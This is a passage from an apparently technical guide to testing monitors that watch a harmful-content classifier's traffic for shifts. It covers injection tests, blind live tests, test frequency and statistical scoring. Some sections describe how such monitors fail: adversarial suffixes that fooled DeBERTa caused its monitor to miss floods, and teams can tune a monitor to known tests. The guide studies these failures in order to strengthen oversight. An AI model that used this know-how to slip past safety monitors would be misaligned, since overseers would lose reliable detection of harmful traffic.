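These results concern simulated shifts in one classifier's traffic. The pool held about 10,000 clean items, so streams of 21,000 must have repeated many of them. The injections changed the kind of content as well as the class mix. Each injected category also included some items that the labelling model judged safe, so an attack share of 11.5% raises the share of content labelled harmful by less than 11.5 points. Sandoval and Topcu call the injected categories "attacks" but state that nothing in their method assumes an adversary, and nobody chose or reworded the items to avoid this monitor. The panel is therefore good evidence that the monitor detects new categories of harm as they become common, but weak evidence of how it would perform against an attacker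 who knows how it works.

### Replay, shadow tests and live injection

Replaying recorded traffic lets the tester easily repeat the same shift a hundred times with different start times, without sending messages to real people. But a replay begins with stored data, so it bypasses the software that collects live messages and may bypass the system that delivers alarms. A replay on a separate computer would succeed even if the live monitor had lost its connection to the filter.

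Ferreira and colleagues cite a study of driving systems in which offline tests gave more optimistic results than tests in a running simulation, because some safety violations appeared only in the simulation. The message filter's decisions also affect its later inputs. A blocked spammer may open a new account or try another wording, and a recording cannot reproduce these reactions.

Recorded attacks can make a replay more realistic. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet and colleagues, 2025) provides timestamped conversations from real users over ten months, including harmless requests and attempts to get around a language model's safeguards. Replaying the conversations in their original order keeps the bursts and gradual changes that random sampling destroys. The conversations are less suitable for measuring detection delay, because the share of attacks and their wording change together, and the shift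 has no known start time. A tester could use such a record as the background and add a controlled shift.

A shadow test is a compromise between replay and live injection. The operator copies the live stream, adds test messages to the copy, and runs a second instance of the monitor on it. The background traffic is therefore current, and users are unaffected. A shadow test can reveal that a threshold set last month no longer suits current messages, but not that the main monitor is disconnected or that its alarms go to someone who has left the company.

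Only live injection tests the whole chain, and it needs strict limits. Test accounts should send messages only to other test accounts, so that no real user receives a threat. The tester should stop when the alarm goes off or the longest tolerable delay has passed. To double the base rate, one message in nine must be a test message. If the longest tolerable delay is 1,000 messages, the tester injects at most 111, and the filter flags about 100 of them, which fits within the moderators' spare capacity of 150 a day. A live test of the smaller rise to 11.5% would take a whole day and use up all of that capacity. It therefore makes sense to test small shifts by replay and to check the live system with occasional large shifts.

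Live injection also creates the risk that a real attack could begin during the test and staff might dismiss it as part of the exercise. The test plan needs someone who knows the schedule, can recognise the test messages immediately and can stop the test. Using only a few test accounts can make the test too easy if the operator monitors traffic by source.

### Blind tests and the example of airport screening

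An announced test, in which the people who run the monitor know that a shift is coming, is enough to check the software. It is also the sensible way to run a first live test, when mistakes in the test itself are most likely. But people who expect an alarm will respond faster than usual, so an announced test shows little about how they would respond to an unexpected one.

Airports have long used blind tests. Threat image projection inserts an artificial image of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray picture of a real passenger's bag during normal screening. Screeners know that the system exists but not which bags it will alter. The system notifies screeners when they miss a projected image. It also notifies them when they find one, so they do not search the bag for a weapon that isn't there.

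People miss rare targets more often than common ones, which is one reason to use threat image projection. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to find tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. The laboratory experiment did not test threat image projection itself, so it supports the reason for using it but does not prove that it works.

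In *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) examined the airport data and recommended combining many results before judging a screener. They also recommended using a large, representative library of threat images and accounting for how difficult each image is, which depends on factors such as the angle of the object and the clutter in the bag. The same precautions apply to message filters, where staff would soon recognise a test that always used the same 50 threats.

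Blind tests could help with alarm fatigue. If a monitor raises 18 false alarms a year on a service that suffers a real attack every few years, staff learn to dismiss its alarms. If the service also ran a blind test every month and the monitor detected them all, 12 of the 30 alarms a year would follow a real change in the traffic. However, staff may then assume that every alarm is a test. They should have to complete the full response to each alarm, even if they suspect a test, before anyone tells them whether it was one.

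Live class-shift tests provide evidence much more slowly than airport screening tests do. A screener examines individual bags and can encounter many projected images in a month, whereas one class-shift test requires hundreds or thousands of messages and produces a single result.

### How often to test

The interval between tests determines how long a broken monitor can go unnoticed. If a monitor fails at a random time and the next test always reveals the failure, the fault goes undetected for half the interval on average. This is about 15 days with monthly tests and about 45 with quarterly ones. Replays take little effort, so an operator could run one automatically every night and run blind live tests once a quarter, on a random date.

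A monitor needs testing after events such as updates as well as on a regular schedule, because a single update can make it ineffective the day after it passes a test. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) is a proposal from the US Defense Department and the research organisation MITRE. It calls "periodic or event-driven revalidation" essential for the whole AI system, and the same reasoning applies to the system's monitor.

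Even an improvement to the filter can make the monitor less sensitive. Suppose an update lowers the filter's false positive rate from 5% to 4%. The normal flag rate falls from 13.5% to 12.6%, but the monitor keeps its old upper limit of about 14.3%. Its power to detect a rise in the base rate to 11.5% within a day then falls from about 90% to about 12%. A doubling of the base rate would still trigger an alarm, so only a test at the smallest shift the monitor is required to detect would reveal the problem.

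The operator should repeat the test after any change to the model, the filter's threshold or the monitor's settings. They should also repeat it when there is a new source of traffic, such as users in another country or a new type of message, because the new traffic can change both the normal flag rate and the filter's error rates. Every update of the reference sample also requires a new test. Sandoval and Topcu's monitor missed two campaigns after traffic from earlier ones had entered its reference sample. After any of these changes, the paired control is as important as the injection, because the first sign of a problem may be a large number of false alarms.

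### What official texts require

Laws and official guidance often tell operators to monitor AI systems, but they rarely tell them to test whether the monitoring works.

Articles 15 and 72 of the European Union's AI Act set requirements for high-risk systems, a category that would probably not include an ordinary message filter. Article 72 requires providers to set up post-market monitoring that actively and systematically collects and analyses data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime. Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks such as data poisoning and inputs designed to cause mistakes. Neither article mentions floods that change the class mix or expressly requires a provider to test its monitor with a simulated attack. A provider could still use the results of an injection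 test as evidence that its measures for detecting attacks work.

The voluntary AI Risk Management Framework (2023) from NIST, the US standards agency, recommends monitoring AI systems in production. It also recommends that organisations evaluate and document how effective their measurement processes are, which comes close to testing the monitor, but it does not specify a method.

The US Food and Drug Administration's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled medical devices recommends plans for monitoring performance after a device goes on sale. *AI Data Security*, which the US agencies CISA and NSA published with partners in May 2025, treats data drift as one of three main areas of risk and recommends continued monitoring of a system's inputs and outputs. Neither document is legally binding. Both advise watching for drift, but neither describes an injection test for the monitor.

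ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence; Security Testing of AI* (2024), a technical report from a European standards body, describes ways to attack a machine-learning model, measure how thoroughly it has been tested, and decide whether it passed. The report explicitly excludes tests of how the model works with the rest of the system. A class-shift monitor is a separate component that depends on the model's output, so a model could pass every test of this kind while its monitor was switched off.

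The National Academies give the most direct advice, which is to make the model fail and check that the monitor detects the failure. But they were advising one branch of the US military, and their advice concerns monitors of a model's performance. A flood of harmful messages can overwhelm the moderators even if the filter's error rates stay the same. An operator who followed the advice literally could therefore never test whether the monitor detects a change in the class mix.

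## Scoring the test and setting a pass mark

An injection test produces a record of which alarms fired, when, and what people did about them. Deciding from this record whether the monitor passes requires several measures, because a bad monitor can do well on any single one. It also requires more trials than most operators would expect.

### Detection rate and false alarms

The detection rate is the share of injected shifts that trigger an alarm within the time limit. It means little unless the tester also states the size of the shift. With a 1% false alarm rate, a daily test on the message filter's flag rate detects practically every doubling of the base rate but only 56% of rises from 10% to 11%.

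A monitor that raises an alarm at every step has a detection rate of 100%, so the tester also needs the false alarm rate on clean streams. That rate isn't enough alone either, because a monitor that never raises an alarm would have a false alarm rate of 0%. *Standardized Evaluation of Machine Learning Methods for Evolving Data Streams* (2022) makes both points and concludes that testers must combine the measures. The false alarm rate also depends on the length of the stream. Sandoval and Topcu found false alarms in 15.6% of clean runs of 19,000 monitored items each. In runs twice as long, the share would be about 29%.

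A detector's score also depends on whether the test counts days or whole drifts. Singh scored detectors by the share of days during a drift on which they raised an alarm. One detector, which trains a classifier to tell current data from reference data, scored at most 46%. A detector with an independent 46% chance of raising an alarm each day would catch over 99% of ten-day drifts.

### Detection delay and missed shifts

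Suppose a tester runs ten tests on each of two monitors and waits five days for an alarm in each test.

| Monitor | Days until the alarm | Average without misses | Average with misses as five days |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, and four misses | 1.5 | 2.9 |
| B | 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 4, 4, 5, 5 | 2.7 | 2.7 |

Monitor B did as well as A in six tests and better in the other four. But if the tester excludes missed shifts, A looks almost twice as fast as B, because A missed the shifts that took B longest to detect.

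Statisticians call a missed shift a censored observation, because the tester knows only that the alarm would have taken more than five days, if it came at all. Counting each miss as five days therefore gives a minimum for the true average. The share of shifts detected by the end of each day is more informative. Both monitors detect 60% within two days, but A stays at 60% while B reaches 100% on the fifth day.

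Published measures handle missed drifts differently. The detection time in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) covers only detected drifts, and the paper notes that this measure does not penalise misses. *Are Concept Drift Detectors Reliable Alarming Systems?* (2022) records "ND" (nothing detected) instead of a delay and reports the probability of a miss separately.

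A tester should count a run as a failure if the monitor raises an alarm before the shift or on the control stream, and should report how many such runs there were. Leong excluded 106 of 800 runs, all with alarms of this kind, and averaged delays over the other 694. To check how much the exclusions mattered, Leong then gave the 106 runs a long artificial delay. Particular pairings of classifier and shift explained 19% of the variation in delay in the original analysis, but only 2% to 3% with the artificial delays. A long delay is the wrong description of these runs, because the monitor had not missed the shift in any of them.

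### Identifying the class and responding

A monitor of a classifier with many classes should also report which class changed. This is difficult because a flood of one class lowers the share of every other class. If the classifier mistakes many scams for threats, a flood of scams also raises the predicted share of threats.

The share of correct identifications can mislead in two ways. If testers inject threats most of the time, a monitor that always reports threats will usually be right. If testers count only detected shifts, a monitor that detects 5 of 60 scam floods and labels all 5 correctly scores 100%. Dividing by all injected shifts and reporting each class separately is safer.

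Time to response runs from the start of the shift to the first useful action, such as taking a labelled sample. Software benchmarks often measure a much shorter interval. Almansour and Tonguz timed only the detector's computation, not the time needed to collect a window of images, because that depends on the application. At 10,000 messages a day, a window of 64 messages takes about nine minutes to fill, so a few milliseconds of computation hardly matter. A fast response is also of little use if a moderator closes the alarm without investigating, so the tester should check what the moderator did as well as when.

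### Why the control has to stay quiet

If the monitor also raises an alarm on the paired control stream, the tester has no good reason to think the shift caused the alarm in the test.

In Leong's benchmark, the monitor raised its first alarm at or after the start of the shift in 732 of 800 runs (91.5%). In 38 of those runs, it also raised an alarm on the control. The rule excludes these, which leaves 694 control-validated detections (86.8%).

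The 86.8% figure combines missed shifts and false alarms, and the tester should report them separately. The monitor eventually raised an alarm in every run with a shift, so all 106 failures were false alarms. An operator who saw only the combined figure might lower the alarm threshold to catch more shifts, which would make the result worse by causing more false alarms.

The rule works best when the control is an exact replay of the test traffic without the injected messages. As in the previous section, a monitor with a 5% daily false alarm rate and no power to detect the shift raises an alarm in about 23% of five-day tests. With an exact replay, the false alarm appears in both streams and the monitor gets no credit, but if the control is a different clean stream, the false alarm usually doesn't recur and the monitor still gets credit in about 17.5% of tests. Leong used the second kind of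 control, with harmless prompts from a separate pool.

The rule can also discard real detections. If a monitor detects a flood on the first day and the control has an unrelated false alarm on the fourth, a strict tester rejects the detection. The tester could reasonably accept an alarm that came much earlier than the control's or indicated a shift in the opposite direction, but they have to write this exception down before the test.

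### What a few trials can show

If a monitor detects each shift with probability p, it detects all of n independent shifts with probability pⁿ. A perfect score therefore supports only a limited claim. The lowest detection rate that is still plausible, at the usual 95% confidence, is the one that would produce a perfect score 5% of the time:

lowest plausible rate = 0.05^(1/n).

| Result | Detection rate it supports, with 95% confidence |
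|---|---|
| 4 of 4 | at least 47% |
| 10 of 10 | at least 74% |
| 29 of 29 | at least 90% |
| 45 of 46 | at least 90% |
| 59 of 59 | at least 95% |

A monitor that misses half of all attacks could therefore succeed in every quarterly test for a year. At that rate, 29 successes would take more than seven years. The operator will have changed the filter or the monitor many times by then, and earlier results may not apply to the current version.

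Engineers who look for cracks in aircraft and spacecraft have the same problem. One standard NASA method also requires 29 specimens, with flaws of one size, to show with 95% confidence that an inspector detects at least 90% of flaws of that size. NASA has also published guidance on demonstrations with fewer specimens, including how to handle false calls.

Good monitors can easily fail under this rule. A monitor that detects 95% of shifts has only a 23% chance of detecting all 29. To have a 90% chance of passing, it would need a true detection rate of 99.6%. Running more trials makes a good monitor more likely to pass, because the operator can then allow some misses. With 46 trials, the operator can allow one miss.

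The same arithmetic applies to false alarms. If a monitor raises no alarms in 60 independent clean windows, its false alarm rate could still be 4.9%. At one window a day, that would be about 18 false alarms a year. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes 299 clean windows without an alarm.

Four successful live tests prove little, but a single failure is a good reason to look for a fault. If the whole chain from filter to moderator worked 99% of the time, a year of quarterly tests would have only about a 4% chance of including a failure.

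### A hundred runs from ten categories

Sandoval and Topcu's monitor detected the injected category in 100 of 100 runs. If these were 100 independent trials, they would support a detection rate of at least 97%. But the runs came from ten categories of harm with ten random seeds each, and what counts as an independent trial depends on the claim being tested.

The repeated runs are useful evidence that the monitor would detect these ten categories again in similar traffic, but they are much weaker evidence that it would detect an eleventh. If fraud is easy to detect with one seed, it will probably be easy with the other nine. In the extreme case, the seeds make no difference and the experiment has only ten trials. Ten successes in ten trials support a detection rate of at least 74%.

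Survey statisticians have a formula for cases in between. With n runs in groups of m, and a correlation of ρ between runs in the same group, the effective number of trials is

n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ).

For 100 runs in groups of ten, a correlation of 0.5 gives about 18 effective trials. Nobody can estimate the correlation from Sandoval and Topcu's detection results, because every run succeeded. The detection delays suggest that it isn't zero, since the slowest category typically took more than twice as long as the fastest. Even the 74% figure depends on the ten categories being a random sample of those that future attacks might use, but they came from one dataset's list, which attackers don't choose from.

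Clean runs can depend on each other too. Sandoval and Topcu's 90 clean runs were versions of a single stream, so their 95% interval for the false alarm rate, 8.8% to 24.7%, is probably too narrow. Leong's interval for the 86.8%, 84.2% to 88.9%, also assumes that the 800 runs were independent, although they came from 20 pairings of classifier and shift. Replaying one day's recording from a hundred different start times tests the monitor on only one day's traffic.

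### Power curves and fair comparisons

A test at one shift size measures the probability of an alarm only at that size. A power curve gives that probability at every size, which makes monitors much easier to compare. The table shows two power curves for the message filter, both for a one-day window.

| Base rate after the shift | 10% (no shift) | 10.5% | 11% | 11.5% | 12% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
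| Power with a 1% false alarm rate | 1% | 14% | 56% | 91% | 99% |
| Power with a 5% false alarm rate | 5% | 35% | 79% | 98% | over 99% |

The two rows describe the same monitor with two different alarm limits. A vendor who reported only that power had risen from 56% to 79% could present a looser limit as a better method. Monitors are therefore comparable only when their measured false alarm rates on clean streams match, since intended rates can be wrong.

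Leong's results show that the choice of limit can greatly affect how many shifts a monitor detects. In one experiment, the shifted prompts gradually rose to 20% of the stream. The KS monitor, which compares the classifier's scores with a reference sample, detected 87% of the shifts when Leong set its limit from 500-prompt clean streams, with a measured false alarm rate of 4%. It detected 67% when the limit came from a larger pool of longer streams, with a measured false alarm rate of 2%.

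A fair comparison also requires giving the monitors equal amounts of reference data. In another of Leong's experiments, a betting test with 500 reference scores detected all ten weak shifts, while the KS monitor, with only 100, detected four. With the same 500 scores, the KS monitor also detected all ten, and did so faster, taking 72 prompts on average compared with 123 for the betting test. Leong withdrew the earlier claim that the betting test was better at detecting weak shifts.

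Testing a monitor at only one false alarm setting can also make it look worse than it is. Average thresholded confidence (ATC) raised an alarm in all 90 of Sandoval and Topcu's clean runs when they allowed false alarms in up to 30% of streams. When they allowed only 5% and set the threshold by replaying clean data, it raised an alarm in eight. They don't report how well ATC detected attacks at that setting, which would have been useful to know.

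Crack inspectors routinely use power curves, which they call probability of detection curves. A handbook on the website of AFGROW, a program that predicts how cracks grow in aircraft, describes two ways to test an inspector. One uses cracks of a single size, as in the 29-specimen method. The other uses cracks of many sizes and fits a curve to the results. The US Air Force prefers the second method because it is more useful. The handbook summarises the curve by the crack size that inspectors detect 90% of the time. A more cautious figure, written a90/95, adds a margin so that the engineer can be 95% confident that inspectors detect cracks of that size at least 90% of the time.

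An operator can report the same figure for a monitor. For the message filter's daily test, it is a base rate of about 11.5%, where power reaches 90%. A cautious estimate from a limited number of trials would be somewhat higher. AFGROW also warns that very large cracks add little information about the curve, because inspectors nearly always find them. For the message filter, the informative range is from about 10.4%, where power is 10%, to 11.5%. A hundred successful tests at a base rate of 20% would provide almost no information about how well the monitor detects a rise to 11%.

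Leong reports the smallest share of shifted prompts that each monitor detected in at least 80% of streams, which is a similar figure without the margin. Each share was tested on only 20 streams. If a monitor detected the shift in 16 of the 20, the result supports a detection rate of at least about 60%, not 80%.

### A scorecard for the message filter

The scorecard below is invented, but its numbers follow from the running example. The operator requires an alarm within one day when 167 additional harmful messages raise the base rate to about 11.5%. The monitor combines the daily test, which has a 1% false alarm rate, with a strict lower limit for falls and a CUSUM that detects large floods quickly. The lower limit and the CUSUM add almost no false alarms.

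The tester replays 60 normal days from different weeks, running each day once unchanged as the control and then with each of three shifts. The tester also runs four blind live tests during the year, two with threats and two with scams, and doubles the base rate in each.

| Measure | Trials | Pass mark | Result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm within a day, 167 threats added | 60 | 54 | 57 | Pass |
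| Alarm within a day, 167 scams added | 60 | 54 | 38 | Fail |
| Alarm within a day, 526 harmful messages removed | 60 | 54 | 59 | Pass |
| Clean days with an alarm | 60 | at most 1 | 1 | Pass |
| Live test: alarm within 1,000 messages | 4 | 4 | 4 | Pass |
| Live test: staff identify threats or scams correctly | 4 | 4 | 4 | Pass |
| Live test: labelled sample within four hours | 4 | 4 | 3 | Fail |

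A detection counts only if the monitor raised no alarm on the control for the same day. It did raise an alarm on one control, so each of the first three rows has one fewer detection.

The pass mark of 54 out of 60 supports a detection rate of at least 80% with 95% confidence. Supporting a rate of 90% would have required a pass mark of 59, and a monitor with a true detection rate of 91% would almost certainly have failed. For false alarms, a result of one in 60 shows only that the rate is below about 7.7% a day. Allowing no false alarms would have failed a monitor with the intended 1% rate nearly half the time.

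To pass, the monitor has to reach the mark for every kind of shift, and every live test has to succeed. An average would have hidden the monitor's weakness on scams, and an attacker who noticed that weakness would send scams. Over all three shifts the monitor detected 154 out of 180, which also supports a rate of at least 80%, so it would have passed under an averaged rule.

Setting a minimum detection rate for the worst class requires enough trials in each class. If a service tests five classes with 20 trials each, and the monitor's true detection rate is 95% in every class, there is still about a one-in-three chance that at least one class will have three or more misses.

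The operator also decides in advance what happens after a failure. In this example, an authorised person freezes all updates to the filter until a retest, and the monitoring team has 14 days to fix the fault. The failure with scams is easy to fix because moderators already see every flagged message and can count the flagged scams separately. There are normally about 140 a day, with a standard deviation of about 12, and the test adds 117 more. The response was late because the alarm arrived on a Saturday, so the operator has to change the weekend rota. If the retest fails, moderators take a labelled sample every day until the monitor passes.

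The team has to record every attempt at the test. A monitor that detects 80% of shifts has a 41% chance of passing a test that requires it to detect four out of four. If the team can repeat the test until the monitor passes and report only the last attempt, the chance of passing within three attempts is 79%.

### How researchers score change detectors

Research on concept drift, a broad term for changes in a data stream, has several standard measures. *How well does Classification Accuracy capture Concept Drift Detection Quality?* (2026) lists the missed detection rate, the mean time to detection and the mean time between false alarms, which is close to the average run length. Computing these measures requires knowing exactly when each drift occurs, so researchers mostly use synthetic streams.

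Some studies instead rebuild a classifier after every alarm and score the detector by the classifier's accuracy. According to the paper, that accuracy does not reliably reflect how well the detector works. Class shift adds a further problem, because the message filter's accuracy barely changes even when harmful messages double.

Papers define "false alarm rate" in several ways. Suppose a monitor raises 18 false alarms in a year and detects two real attacks. *Are Concept Drift Detectors Reliable Alarming Systems?* divides false alarms by the number of clean batches, which gives about 5% for daily batches. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* counts false alarms per unit of time, which here gives 18 a year. *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (2026) divides them by the number of alarms, excluding repeated alarms for the same drift, which gives 90%.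 This last rate depends on how often attacks happen, just as a filter's precision depends on the base rate. If the operator also ran ten tests that year and the monitor detected them all, the rate would fall to 60% without any improvement in the monitor.

Researchers often want one number for ranking detectors, and the mean time ratio provides one. They usually calculate it as

(mean time between false alarms / mean time to detection) × (1 − missed detection rate).

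A monitor with a false alarm every 20 days, a delay of one day and no misses scores 20. A monitor with a false alarm every 100 days and the same delay scores 40 even if it misses 60% of attacks, though few operators would choose it over the first.

The best-known combined score comes from the Numenta Anomaly Benchmark, which *Evaluating Real-time Anomaly Detection Algorithms* (2015) introduced for detectors of unusual events in a stream. The scorer draws a window around each true anomaly and counts only the first detection inside it. In the form that *Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics* (2025) gives, the reward is proportional to

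2 / (1 + e^(5y)) − 1,

where y is the position in the window, from −1 at the start to 0 at the end. A detection at the start earns 0.99, one in the middle 0.85 and one at the end nothing. Misses and false alarms cost points, and a false alarm just after a window costs less than one long after it. The scorer then rescales the total so that a perfect detector gets 100 and one that never raises an alarm gets 0. Different profiles set different penalties, for users who mind misses or false alarms more.

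This scoring rewards early detection, and a detector that never raises an alarm can't score well. But the single score can hide differences that matter. Suppose there are ten attacks, a miss loses 1 point and a false alarm loses 0.1. A monitor that detects nine attacks immediately with no false alarms scores 90, and so does one that detects all ten immediately with 20 false alarms. A miss also forfeits the reward for a detection, so these penalties make one missed attack as bad as 20 false alarms. Different penalties could rank the monitors differently.

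*Precision and Recall for Time Series* (2018) summarises Nidhi Singh and Craig Olinsky's objections that the scorer has to fix the window size in advance, that the function is ambiguous and contains "magic numbers", and that the score has no lower bound. The paper adds that in one of its own comparisons the score did not distinguish well enough between two detectors' behaviour.

Scores that depend on the exact time of an alarm are also sensitive to how the monitor dates it. *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed* (2020) notes that algorithms may mark the start, the middle or the end of the same unusual stretch, and that a scorer without some tolerance will favour one format over another. This can easily happen with the message filter. If a flood starts at noon on Tuesday and a daily monitor dates its alarm to the start of Tuesday, a strict scorer will count the alarm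 as twelve hours early. The tester should instead use the time the alarm reached someone.

Scorers also disagree about repeated alarms. *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* identifies them but does not count them as false. *A Problem-Oriented Taxonomy of Evaluation Metrics for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) describes scores that penalise several detections of the same event, and warns that a preference for compact detections distorts the evaluation of continuous monitoring. A second alarm during a long flood can help an operator by showing that the flood hasn't stopped. The scorecard counts only the first alarm, but the tester could record the rest separately.

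### Tuning a monitor to the test

Once a team knows what the test contains, it can improve the score without improving the monitor. If the tester always doubles the base rate with the same 50 threats, the team can choose a window that suits a doubling, or add a rule that recognises the 50 threats. Even without cheating, if a team tries 20 settings and keeps the one with the best test result, that result will be partly due to luck and will overstate how well the monitor detects new attacks.

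Some of Leong's results show that a good score against one kind of attack may be little evidence of how a monitor will perform against another. In the main benchmark, every run eventually produced an alarm, including those with suffixes that an algorithm had optimised to fool a classifier. In a separate experiment, Leong used only 22 prompts whose suffixes had fooled DeBERTa, one of the four classifiers. The monitor of DeBERTa's scores missed the shift in 38 of 40 runs, because DeBERTa gave most of these prompts the same low scores as harmless ones. The 40 runs reused the same few prompts, so they are poor evidence of how often such attacks would succeed, but they show that a monitor can fail on the inputs an attacker would most like to send.

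A tester can hold back some kinds of shift for the test. Sandoval and Topcu held back all ten reported categories when they chose three of their monitor's settings. Raising one of them from 0.95 to 0.99 delayed detection by 28%, and lowering it to 0.90 produced more false alarms than they allowed. If they had chosen the settings on the ten reported categories, the results could have overstated the monitor's performance. For the message filter, the team might develop the monitor with threats while the tester keeps scams and dilution for the test.

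A held-back shift shows how the monitor handles surprises only the first time it is used. Once the team has corrected a failure with scams, the next test with scams measures whether the correction worked. The tester should therefore use new messages, shift sizes and start times in each round. But a lower score in a new round may only mean that the new material was harder. Including a small fixed set in every round makes results comparable over time, as long as the pass mark also depends on the new material.

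The tester should also be independent of the team that builds the monitor. The tester chooses the held-back shifts, stores the labelled messages where the team can't read them, and reports the result to someone who doesn't need the monitor to pass. In a small company, the tester may be one person from another department. The tester needs to tell the team enough about a failure to fix it, but each detail revealed makes that part of the test easier next time. A reasonable compromise is to disclose the kind and size of the shift the monitor missed but keep the messages secret.
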